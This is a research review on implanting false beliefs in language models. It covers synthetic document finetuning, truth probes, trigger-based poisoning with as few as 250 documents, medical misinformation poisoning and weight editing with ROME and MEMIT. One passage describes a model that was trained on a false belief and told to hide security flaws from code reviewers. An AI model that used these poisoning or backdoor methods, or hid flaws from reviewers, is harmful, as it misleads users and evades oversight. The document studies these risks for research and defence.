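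Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the trained models still believed the implanted claims when challenged. They told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, but this lowered belief only slightly. When asked to find the errors in a text that asserted the false claim, the models usually missed the crucial one. In four-turn debates, Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions and argued for the truth, and the trained models often argued back with supporting details from the universe context.

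Egregious claims held up much less well. A model trained heavily on the false law of gravity used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to critique a text. Wang and colleagues saw the same split in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their most demanding test also presented the true and false descriptions side by side and asked which was more likely. The false version scored highest for events after the training text ended, lower for earlier events, and lowest for egregious falsehoods.

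Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce belief in the falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. To lengthen its reasoning, they asked for up to 30 steps of thought, told it to imagine spending a whole working day on the question, or forced it to use a fixed number of tokens. In one transcript, the model noted that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. The model changed sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it tended to move toward the truth on egregious claims but toward the falsehood on plausible ones.

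This result may not hold for stronger reasoning models. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens because Qwen had begun to repeat itself. Models that can reason productively for much longer have more chances to notice a contradiction. Slocum and colleagues point out that current training may give models little reason to question what they already believe.

### What the probes can and can't find

Most implanted claims passed the weaker of the two tests on internal activations, a standard truth probe, but the most egregious ones failed. This probe learns what separates true from false statements in general, so it might miss a more specific trace left by training on falsehoods.

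Slocum and colleagues looked for that trace with an adversarial probe, which they fitted on statements that included implanted claims labelled with their real truth values. The 60 topics were 20 false and 20 true claims that they had implanted in Llama 3.1 8B and 20 facts that the model already knew. They fitted the probe on 59 topics and tested it on the remaining one. If the probe still classifies a false claim correctly, the activations must contain some pattern that marks implanted falsehoods across different subjects. The probe correctly classified most of the false claims, but not those about events after the training text ended or three of the five about earlier events.

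A probe that can tell implanted claims apart isn't necessarily detecting disbelief. Slocum and colleagues examined what one adversarial probe relied on and found features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which would fit a model that treats the claim as a supposition. But they also found features for how normal or conventional a statement is. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text did, and the probe may have picked up on that. The true implanted claims don't rule this out if only the documents for false claims emphasize how surprising those claims are.

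### Putting the false claim in the prompt

SDF normally needs a new round of training for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger tried to replace these with a single round, using a method called prompt-conditioned SDF. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts and put the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They computed the loss only on the document. The model is meant to learn to treat whatever appears in the tag as established knowledge, even facts it has never trained on.

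On simple questions, the rate of belief in unseen false facts was 0.09 in the original model. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after training on 10,000. Each fact came with 100 documents, so the rise to 0.65 took about 10,000 documents, and the further rise of 0.21 took about a million more. After the first 100 facts, the rate rose by roughly 0.1 for every tenfold increase in data.

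Once the model has learned the rule, a new false claim requires no extra training. But the rule is less reliable outside the setting where the model learned it, and most of the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the belief rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000.

These beliefs were also easier to dislodge. In one test, a user asked the model whether it was sure, said that reliable sources disagreed, and then told it to correct itself. Models trained with ordinary SDF on 10,000 documents about a single fact kept their answers more often than the prompt-conditioned model did. The prompt-conditioned model was weak on egregious facts and on events after the end of its training text. It had no prior knowledge of those events, so it tended to name the prompt as its source. A lack of prior knowledge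 makes a claim easier for a model to accept, but apparently harder to present as something it already knew.

Because a model can learn to stop mentioning the tag without becoming any more convinced, Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside it. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words. The last step of a language model turns its final activations into a score for every possible next word. The lens estimates what a middle layer's activations would contribute to that last step:

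word scores = U · norm(J · h)

Here h is the list of activations at the middle layer, J is a fitted matrix that approximates how changes at that layer affect the final layer, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and U is the model's matrix for scoring words. The researchers counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared while the model processed an answer based on the false claim.

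In the original model, such words appeared well above the baseline. In an ordinary SDF model, they appeared for other false claims but not for the one it was trained on. In the prompt-conditioned model, a false claim in the tag looked much like a true one, so that model wasn't obviously registering the claim as false while answering as if it were true.

Much of the effect seems to come from the tag, though. When Sutradhar and Roger put false statements in the prompt without the tag, the trained models showed less sign of registering them as false than the original model did, but inside the tag that sign almost disappeared. The tag may make the model believe the statement, or it may switch off whatever process normally checks it. A lens that detects words like "false" can't distinguish the two.

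Results from a larger model add to the doubt. After training on thousands of facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the claim about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, so it was mostly following the tag. Sutradhar and Roger suspect that more capable models could be harder to convince because they have stronger priors and are better at noticing conflicts, although one larger model is weak evidence for a trend. So far, ordinary SDF has not become less effective as model size increases.

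### Is the model only playing along?

Role-play could also account for some of these results. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises this concern about SDF. Researchers check whether SDF has worked with essentially the same tests they use for any other belief, so if an ordinary model can pass those tests by role-playing, a fine-tuned one can too. A model may also hold a claim in one context and not in another, which the paper attributes mostly to the content of the claim, not to how the model acquired it.

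Some of the tests are easy to fool. When Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a false claim was true, it scored well on both open and multiple-choice questions. Persuasive system prompts also reversed the readings of standard truth probes about as well as SDF did, yet the models abandoned those claims under challenge. A reversed reading therefore doesn't rule out that a model is merely going along with the claim.

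One reply is that pretence tends to break down under scrutiny. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend and also to scrutinise its own reasoning, it did poorly, whereas SDF models changed little under the same scrutiny instruction. Wang and colleagues found that putting the true description in the system prompt reversed their SDF models' multiple-choice answers but had less effect on their free-form answers. Further fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning also left the implanted beliefs in place. However, a model that has learned to stay in character whatever the user asks would pass these tests too.

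Slocum and colleagues ran a more telling experiment, in which they deliberately trained a model to pretend. They used synthetic conversations that asserted false claims, each under a prompt explaining that the claims were false and that the model must treat them as true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model no longer showed belief in the claims, unlike a model trained on plain documents. If ordinary SDF worked by teaching the model to pretend, it is hard to see why making the pretence explicit would stop it from working.

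Warning the model had much less effect. The same team labelled every document as a fake inserted to make language models believe something false, and in another version listed the false parts. The warnings weakened belief in egregious claims but barely changed belief in more plausible ones, even though the model could identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked. First training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining SDF also made no difference. For plausible claims, at least, being able to identify a text as false doesn't seem to stop a model from learning the claims in it.

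The role-play objection is much stronger for egregious claims. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the false claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment telling them to ignore it, then instructed the model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. The model almost always recognised the claim as false in the side-by-side test, but it still sometimes put such comments in its code. A model can therefore act on a claim that it rejects when it considers the claim directly, so using a claim in a task is not enough to show that the model believes it.

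Wang and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a model shouldn't be able to tell implanted claims from true ones even after it is fine-tuned to do so. An adversarial probe is a weaker version of this test, because it can only separate activations linearly, while a fine-tuned model could use them in more complicated ways. Claims that the probe can tell from true ones would presumably fail the stricter test as well. The main candidates for passing it are therefore the false news events, which conflict least with what the model had learned.

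## What happens when contradicting text is added to a model's later training?

When researchers implant a claim, almost all the new text about it supports it, whereas ordinary continued pretraining includes conflicting text. A company that updates its model on a year's worth of web pages will pick up some pages that give 450°F and many more that give 350°F, because its filters mostly catch spam and toxic language, not plausible errors. The outcome then depends on how much the false pages influence the model compared with the true ones.

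In the main experiment that mixed true and contradicting text, the models ended up favouring whichever version made up most of the new text, even though they had already learned the true one in pretraining. If this holds more widely, the amount of true text in an update protects a consensus fact more than the model's earlier training does.

### An even contest

Churina and colleagues continued training four Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-established facts. For each fact, GPT-5 proposed a believable wrong answer and the researchers checked it by hand. The wrong answers included Marseille as the capital of France, the tiger as the fastest animal, and 78 as the atomic number of gold. Each training passage stated either the true or the false version in a social media, encyclopedia, news, forum or academic style. Each model trained for 12,000 steps on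 four short passages at a time, or about 900 passages per fact.

The corpus contained only true and false versions of these facts, so a half-false corpus has equal amounts of each. The models had also been trained on the true versions many times in pretraining. If that gave the true versions a lasting advantage, models trained on a half-false corpus should still give the true answers clearly more often than the false ones.

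| False share of the text | False answers, all model sizes | Log-odds of the true answer, 3B model | Toy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 | +2.2 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 55–64% | −4.5 | −2.2 |
| 100% | 55–64% | −7.3 | keeps falling |

The second column counts the answers the models wrote out. The third gives the average log-odds of the true answer against the false one at the end of training, computed from the first token of each answer. The last gives the log-odds at which the toy model would settle, which depend only on the share of false text.

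When half the text was false, the models wrote the trained falsehood in 27–33% of answers and neither answer in roughly 25–35%, which leaves between 32% and 48% correct. So the models probably wrote the true answer slightly more often than the false one, although the falsehood was slightly ahead in the log-odds.

The 10% and 90% rows swap the proportions of true and false text. With 90% true text, the log-odds were between 3 and 4 in favour of the true answer, and with 90% false text, they were 4.5 in favour of the false answer. If the truth had a lasting advantage, the first number would have been larger, but it was slightly smaller. Results varied a lot between facts (the standard deviation was between 3 and 6), so the difference may well be noise.

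The figures for the even contest, in which half the text was false, need some caution because Churina and colleagues have reported different ones. Their 2025 workshop summary called factual beliefs "strikingly unstable", and the October 2025 version of their paper reported flip rates mostly above 60% for the even contest. The table uses the lower figures from their February 2026 revision, but that revision's abstract still gives a flip rate of over 55% for false shares of 50–100%. If the higher figures were right, the false text would have prevailed more often than the true text in the even contest. Neither version suggests that the truth has a large advantage.

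These results describe the models' final preferences, not how much training it took to reach them. With enough training, the toy model's final state no longer depends on its starting point, so a real model could strongly resist a falsehood at first and still end up where it would have without that resistance. Evidence about speed is limited. When all the text was false, the Qwen models' preferences visibly shifted after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 80 short passages per fact. That is far fewer than the 2,000 or more documents it took to get Llama 3.3 70B to assert an implanted claim. But the Qwen models are much smaller, no unrelated text diluted the false passages, and a shift in preference between two given answers is easier to produce than an unprompted assertion.

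### Why the flips look sudden

Models often kept preferring the true answer for a long stretch of training, then switched quickly. Churina and colleagues suggest that false associations stay latent until exposure passes a critical threshold, and then quickly dominate.

A simpler explanation for the sudden flips is that the curves show only which answer is ahead. If the true answer's lead shrinks steadily from 5 to 0.1, the curve stays flat, then jumps when the lead disappears. In the toy model, even the false answer's probability rises late. A one-in-a-million claim takes 14.8 units of training to reach even odds, and the first 9.2 bring it to only 1%. So the flips don't require a threshold, although they don't rule one out.

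A developer who tests only a model's answers during an update may get very little warning before those answers change. Tracking the log-odds would show much earlier that the true answer was becoming less likely.

### Which facts and which questions flip

Common facts may have shifted further than specialised ones because their false answers were more plausible. Results on individual questions also suggest that the size of the shift depends a lot on the false answer.

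Churina and colleagues ranked the questions by reliability in each of nine runs, which varied in model size, learning rate and share of false text. The question about the fastest animal was near one end of the ranking in all nine, and a question about what hockey players hit was near the other end in seven. Both questions are about everyday facts, so the difference can't be due to how common the facts are.

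The false answer to the hockey question was "ball" instead of "puck", and some of the "false" passages described street hockey, in which players do hit a ball. Such passages barely contradict what the model learned earlier and mostly add a context in which "ball" is right. Training a model to say that the capital of France is Marseille contradicts its earlier training more directly, because no similar context makes that answer right.

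A model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. After one model first switched to "ball", it gave that answer when asked directly, but it still described a small, hard disc of vulcanised rubber when asked to complete a sentence about the object. Its answers were already unreliable before the training. It said "puck" when asked directly, but answered "no" when asked whether a puck is what hockey players hit, and answered "hockey stick" to a multiple-choice question where that was not one of the options. Some of what looks like resistance or change in models this small is probably inconsistency.

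The change also carried over only partly to Russian. Correct answers to the same questions became less common in Russian too, but unclear answers replaced them more often than the trained falsehood did.

### Is the truth still in there?

A model that answers "tiger" may have lost the fact about cheetahs, or it may have kept the fact and learned to override it. To investigate, Churina and colleagues used a logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to the activations of earlier layers. In one 36-layer model that had switched its answer to "tiger", "cheetah" still scored higher until about layer 26. Its lead then collapsed, and by the last layer "tiger" scored much higher. Averaged over all 52 questions, most of the corruption also appeared in the last third of the layers whenever at least half the text was false.

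This would fit a model that retrieves the truth and then overrides it. But in the middle layers the average preference was close to zero even early in training, so the lens could not detect much of a preference there. The corruption may appear only in the later layers because answers become readable there. Individual questions also differed, and one in which the okapi replaced the zebra flipped as early as layer 9.

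The researchers also tried activation patching, in which they ran a flipped model on a question but replaced its activations at one layer, or a few neighbouring layers, with those of an unpoisoned model. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases, and worked best in the late layers. Changing activations in a small part of the network can therefore often undo a flip, but this doesn't show that the flipped model still encoded the true answer, because the replacement activations came from a model that did.

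However, some evidence suggests that the false answers may have been more than memorised phrases. When the researchers asked flipped models to explain these answers, models early in training often produced coherent arguments. One argument was that helium's atomic number is 4 because its nucleus has four protons (it has two). But the prompt supplied the false answer, and an ordinary small model might also produce an argument for it. After more training, the models still gave false answers, but their explanations deteriorated into repeated statements such as "5 × 6 = 25".

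### What small models and a narrow corpus leave open

That breakdown is a sign of how unusual the training was. A real update contains text on millions of subjects, while these models trained on text about the same 52 facts for 12,000 steps, so it is hard to tell which effects come from the text being false and which come from it being so repetitive.

Before training, the three-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Its average score fell by between 0.12 and 0.16 in the runs with false text. When Churina and colleagues trained the same model on the same schedule with no false text, its score fell by 0.15 to 0.17 at later checkpoints. At this model size, the narrow corpus could therefore account for the whole drop, which they attribute to the false text.

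Training on such narrow text may also exaggerate how easily a model's true answers can be changed to false ones. In a normal update, the passages about Paris would appear among many others that mention the Louvre, the French government or the Paris Olympics, and some of these would indirectly support the true answer. After training on mostly false text, the largest model, with seven billion parameters, gave at least as many false answers as the smaller ones. So there is no sign that resistance grows with size in this range, but current frontier models are much larger.

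### Does it help to label the false text?

Slocum and colleagues added warnings to their documents that the text was false, but the warnings had little effect except on egregious claims. A developer who keeps false text in the training data therefore may not be able to rely on marking it as false.

The training loss may explain this. On a page headed "Everything below is false", the words "bake the cake at" are still followed by "450", so training still raises the probability of "450" in that position. The model could learn to make the claim only on pages with the warning, but the loss doesn't penalise it for saying 450°F everywhere unless the training data also includes unlabelled pages that say 350°F. For egregious claims, the model's existing knowledge may partly serve the same purpose as those pages. If this explanation is right, labels should work much better when the training data also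 includes plenty of true text on the same subject.

Rebuttals differ somewhat because they argue against the claim and usually give the right answer. Still, an article that repeats a myth ten times to debunk it and states the truth once shares many word sequences with an article that spreads the myth. Plain statements of the truth are probably a safer correction. In Churina and colleagues' tests, mixing in nine true passages for every false one kept the trained falsehood to 5–9% of answers without any rebuttals.

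### Share or count?

The Qwen experiment doesn't separate the effect of the share of false text from the effect of the number of false passages. The total stayed fixed, so the two rose together, from about 90 false passages per fact at 10% to about 830 at 90%. The distinction matters a lot for large models. If the share matters, it would take ten times as many false pages to mislead a model trained on ten times as much text, whereas the same few pages would work on any model if only the number matters.

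In the toy model, the effect of contradicting text depends on what the rest of the text is about. The false answer's probability p settles at F/(F + T), where F and T are the numbers of false and true pages on the same question. Adding true pages about cakes therefore lowers p, while adding pages on other subjects, even a billion about football, leaves it unchanged. The false answer reaches even odds when F equals T, so the number of false pages needed grows with the number of true ones.

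Now suppose the training teaches a response to a trigger, a phrase that almost never occurs elsewhere. No other page shows what should follow it, so T is zero and p climbs towards 1 however large the rest of the dataset is. The model still needs enough examples to raise the response from a very low starting probability, but the number needed doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found this for triggers. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for the larger ones. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the ordinary ones. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then the trigger, then random tokens. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, gives an example that opens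 with a sentence about how plant cells absorb phosphate, followed by multilingual nonsense.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, so that the trigger made a model produce gibberish while its other output stayed normal. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. Similarly, when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the success rate.

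The 250 poisoned documents were the only source of information about the trigger, whereas documents about vaccines compete with everything else in the training data on that subject. The result therefore does not show that 250 documents can change what a large model believes about vaccines or cakes. Souly and colleagues describe their attacks as a narrow subset of backdoors and leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

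Two other studies did test beliefs. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tried four attacks. Three used triggers. The fourth used short conversations that favoured the wrong answer to 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Everest, and one product in each of 50 pairs, such as HP printers over Epson. It had no trigger because it was meant to affect anyone who asked.

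*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) tested the effect of medical misinformation in training data. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, which quotes the paper, the researchers generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours and inserted some of them into The Pile, a widely used training dataset.

| Study | What the text taught | Competing text? | Amount | Share of all text | Result |
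|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | No | 250 documents (420,000 tokens) | 0.00016–0.0035% | Worked at all sizes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | No | 1 million tokens | 0.001% | Survived chat training |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 comparisons | Yes, for the facts | 100 million tokens | 0.1% | More answers favoured the planted side |
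| Futurism, on the medical study | Vaccine misinformation | Yes | 2,000 articles (1 million tokens) | 0.001% | 4.8% more harmful content |

Zhang and colleagues tested doses as small as the 0.001% in the second row only for the gibberish attack, which was their most potent. They tested false comparisons only at 0.1%, a hundred times as much text.

But that larger budget comes to about a million tokens per comparison if spread evenly over all 100. That is about as much as in the medical study, and close to the lower end of what it takes to implant a single claim in Llama 3.3 70B. Each comparison had only 40 training questions, so the models must have been trained on near-identical exchanges many times. Less text, or more varied text, might have been enough, but the experiment didn't measure the minimum.

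The comparison attack survived the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. After that training, the largest model generated a reply to a user that called Texas slightly smaller than California and gave made-up areas for both. Chat training did remove one of the trigger attacks, which was meant to make models comply with harmful requests. So a falsehood isn't always easier to remove than a trigger, even though true text in the training data contradicts it.

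The medical result is the more surprising of the two, because medical text is plentiful. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* lists how often each medical concept appears in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common, and the names of specific medications are among the rarest. Most of the mentions come from research papers and abstracts. Under the toy model, a fixed number of false articles should affect claims about a rare drug much more than claims about strokes. The overall effect was also modest. Harmful content increased by 4.8%, which shows that the false articles changed some answers, but not that the model came to reject vaccines.

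Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically make 0.1% of a model's pretraining data false. Earlier work estimated that someone could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the snapshots that developers download are taken. Wikipedia made up about 4.3% of the dataset Zhang and colleagues used, so an attacker could control up to 0.27% of it this way.

Continued pretraining probably gives an attacker a better opportunity than initial pretraining. In the toy model, only text in the current training mix shifts the answer. Pages from initial pretraining determine the language model's starting answer, but they don't counteract false text in later training unless the developer includes them again. If an update contains twenty false pages and two true ones about an obscure drug, 91% of its pages on that drug are false, however many true pages were in the initial pretraining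 data.

The formula is too simple in at least one respect, because text on other subjects also has some effect. After Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, they continued training it on clean text that never contained the trigger. The switching gradually faded, although the formula predicts it would persist. Unrelated text presumably changes weights that the new behaviour depends on, and it might weaken an implanted falsehood, or a true fact, in the same way.

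None of these studies held the number of false pages fixed while varying the number of true pages on the same claim. Tian and Rizoiu's experiment on capital cities came closest. It held the true statements fixed and varied the false ones, and the smaller model's preferences roughly matched the shares of true and false statements. The missing experiment would give two series of models the same number of false pages, adding more and more unrelated text in one series and more and more true text about the claim in the other. If the toy model is roughly right, the false pages should keep working in the first series and fail in the second.

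## Are well-known facts harder to overwrite by editing the weights directly?

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights directly, without training it on new pages about the subject, true or false. If 350°F were still harder to replace than an obscure fact, the number of pages supporting each answer during the update couldn't be the reason.

In experiments so far, how well established the old fact is in a model makes little difference to whether an edit succeeds. How improbable the new answer was before the edit matters more, at least in older models. Most edits are shallow, whether they insert a falsehood or correct a mistake.

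### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which AlphaEdit and several other editing methods build on, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, retrieves a fact. They scrambled the subject's name in prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. Restoring activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, had a strong effect. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward modules, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time.

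ROME treats a weight matrix W in one of these modules as a store of keys and values. The key is the list of activations that enters the matrix and identifies the subject. The value is the list that comes out, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome takes three steps:

1. The algorithm runs the model on the tower's name after about 50 short random openings and averages the activations to get the key, k\*.
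2. It leaves the weights alone and adjusts the module's output until the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones. The result is the new value, v\*.
3. It writes the pair into the matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Ŵ is the edited matrix, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys produced by a sample of Wikipedia text, so C summarises the directions of keys from other text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, and of all the changes that achieve this, the formula gives the one that least disturbs the outputs for the sampled keys.

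The edit takes the same amount of work whether the new claim is true or false. The old fact's frequency also cancels out of the formula. If the Wikipedia sample had mentioned the tower n more times, each time producing the key k\*, that would add n·k\*k\*ᵀ to C. This would shrink C⁻¹k\* and the denominator of Λ by the same factor, leaving Ŵ unchanged. In the toy model of training, by contrast, n extra pages about Paris would pull the answer back toward Paris.

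Any asymmetry must therefore come from somewhere else. Finding a v\* that produces an improbable answer might take more work, or the new answer might fit badly with related facts or fail to last.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false claims that the model initially scored low. GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22% of cases before editing and in 100% afterwards, or 96% when they reworded the prompt. Fine-tuning a single layer also reached 100%, but it often changed the answers for similar subjects. The test showed no sign that well-known facts resist editing, but it is lenient, because an edit succeeds even if the false answer is only slightly more probable than the true one.

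### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit add

ROME was designed to change one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several layers and can make about a hundred times as many edits as earlier methods.

It also replaces ROME's exact fit with a compromise that minimises the total error on old and new keys together. This lets frequency back in. For one edit at one layer, the share of the desired change that MEMIT writes is

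q / (1 + q), where q = k\*ᵀC₀⁻¹k\*

and C₀ is a weighted version of C. If the old keys include n copies of k\*, this share can't exceed 1/(n + 1), which is also the toy model's result for one false page among n true ones. In practice MEMIT has several layers in which to make up the shortfall.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds protection for other knowledge. Before applying a change Δ, it multiplies it by a matrix P that removes the directions used by a set of keys K₀ whose outputs should stay the same. Since PK₀ is zero (approximately, in practice),

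(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

This protects the Louvre's location when someone edits the Eiffel Tower's, but does nothing to favour true edits over false ones.

### Improbable answers and familiar facts

Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, tested whether surprising claims are harder to edit into a model. They measured how "perplexing" a new answer was by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it before the edit. They took the same measurement after the edit, when a higher value meant the edit had been less effective. The table gives the correlation between the two measurements over 2,000 CounterFact claims per model.

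| Model | Fine-tuning one layer | LoRA | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| GPT-J | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant, but they vary widely in size. Surprise accounts for about 41% of the variation in the strongest case and less than half a percent in the weakest.

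A positive correlation here doesn't require any special resistance to editing. If an edit raised the log-probability of every new answer by the same amount, the answers that started out less probable would still be less probable afterward, and the correlation would be perfect. If it made them all equally probable, there would be no correlation. The figures therefore show how much of the starting gap remains after the edit. MEMIT's compromise may explain why more of the gap remained than under ROME in the two GPT-2 models, since writing a fixed share of a larger change leaves a larger shortfall. But that wouldn't explain why the gap nearly disappeared in GPT-J, the largest of the three models.

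Ge and colleagues also compared specific falsehoods, such as a British Shorthair being a kind of dog, with abstract ones, such as a cat being a kind of plant. The abstract falsehoods were less probable in every model before editing. But they were significantly harder to write into the model in only three of the twelve combinations of model and method, all of which used ROME or MEMIT on GPT-2.

The paper only briefly mentions its most relevant result for consensus facts, which is that in early tests the probability of the original answer had no significant correlation with the success of the edit. This can be true even though the probability of the new answer matters, because a model chooses among thousands of possible words. It might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9, "Rome" one in a thousand and "plant" one in a billion. Knowing the probability of "Paris" therefore tells us little about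 which of the other words would be hard to edit in.

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead varied how familiar the subject was. They edited five models to insert common-sense falsehoods, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", and "long-tail" falsehoods with rare terms, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination" (osteoblasts are cells that build bone). Before editing, the models gave the intended false answer to at most 5% of the standard questions. The table shows the models' average scores after editing.

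| Method | Question | Common-sense falsehoods | Long-tail falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Standard wording | 74% | 65% |
| ROME | Synonym for the subject | 50% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | Standard wording | 60% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | Synonym for the subject | 49% | 32% |

On average, the common-sense falsehoods were easier to insert than the falsehoods about obscure facts, although they were harder to insert on the standard questions in three of the ten pairings of model and method. If prior knowledge protected a fact, the common-sense falsehoods should have been harder to insert, because models usually know what vaccines contain and rarely know what osteoblasts impede.

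The gap was widest when the question used a synonym, such as "immunizations" for "vaccines". A model trained on a lot of text about vaccines has learned that the two words mean nearly the same thing, so editing a fact about one can also change its answers about the other. Knowledge about a subject may therefore help a falsehood spread to other wordings.

These results are compatible with those of Ge and colleagues. The claim that vaccines contain microchips is a popular conspiracy theory, so "microchips" may already be a fairly probable continuation even for a model that usually gives the right answer. Long-tail answers are also often long technical words, which may be harder to write for reasons unrelated to belief.

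### Is it easier to insert an error than to correct one?

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, came close to comparing edits toward the facts with edits away from them. They used a small network trained to produce edits to try to change a question-answering model's wrong answers. The edits worked 94.5% of the time when the new answer was the correct one, and 97.4% of the time when it was another answer that the model already considered likely.

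*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) cites this result as showing that falsehoods are easier to inject than mistakes are to correct. That overstates the result. The alternatives were easier targets because the model already gave them a fairly high probability, which the correct answers often lacked. Ge and colleagues measured the same effect of prior probability, but here it favored false answers over correct ones.

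*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a larger comparison, although its purpose was to examine how researchers test edits. When the usual tests score each word of an answer, they give the model the correct words before it, and they ignore anything the model writes beyond the length of the target. A model that answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics by repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" without stopping could get full marks. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 2 write its own answers and had another model grade them, six editing methods averaged a 38.5% success rate, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

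They applied the stricter test to CounterFact, where the new answers are false, and to QAEdit, their own collection of questions the model had answered incorrectly, where the new answers are correct. The table averages their results over three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

| Method | False answers: original question | False answers: reworded | Corrections: original question | Corrections: reworded |
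|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86% | 47% | 61% | 47% |
| MEMIT | 86% | 53% | 59% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 84% | 42% | 58% | 55% |

On the original questions, all three methods were much better at inserting falsehoods (CounterFact) than at correcting errors (QAEdit). Differences between the datasets could explain this without any preference for falsehood. CounterFact draws its answers from a limited set of mostly common words, while QAEdit asks for all kinds of names and dates and was built from questions the model couldn't answer. The advantage for falsehoods also disappears or reverses when the question is reworded. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that established facts strongly resist direct edits.

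Corrections didn't last well either. After 1,000 successive corrections, ROME's success rate was 0.1%. Yang and colleagues were already using the repaired version of ROME from *Rebuilding ROME*, in which Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli traced the method's sudden breakdowns to irregularities in its code. These edits were all true, so they can't have faded because they were false.

Established answers seem to have some protection against accidental change. In the 2021 experiments by Hase and colleagues, an edit to one answer left about 96% of the model's other correct answers unchanged, but only about 75% of its incorrect ones. The model probably favored its correct answers over the alternatives by a wider margin, so a small disturbance was less likely to change them. But a deliberate edit can be made large enough to overcome that margin.

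### Does related knowledge follow the edit?

If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should also place the tower in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls such further changes ripple effects and reports that prominent editing methods often fail to produce them. The table works through this example, but its last column gives what researchers have found for each kind of question, not for this particular edit.

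| Question after the edit | Consistent answer | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | Rome | The answer changes |
| Where is the Iron Lady (the tower's nickname)? | Rome | The answer changes in some cases |
| Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy | The answer often fails to change |
| Which famous iron tower stands in Rome? | The Eiffel Tower | The answer needs a separate edit |
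| Where is the Louvre? | Paris | The answer mostly stays the same, as it should |

The edited model fails the question about Rome's tower because ROME changes what one matrix returns for the tower's key, but this question supplies Rome's key, whose output the formula is designed to preserve. The question about the country does supply the tower's key, but the algorithm chose the new value to produce the word "Rome", and the model may still retrieve "France" by another route. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that models do worst on such two-step questions and that accuracy falls further with more steps.

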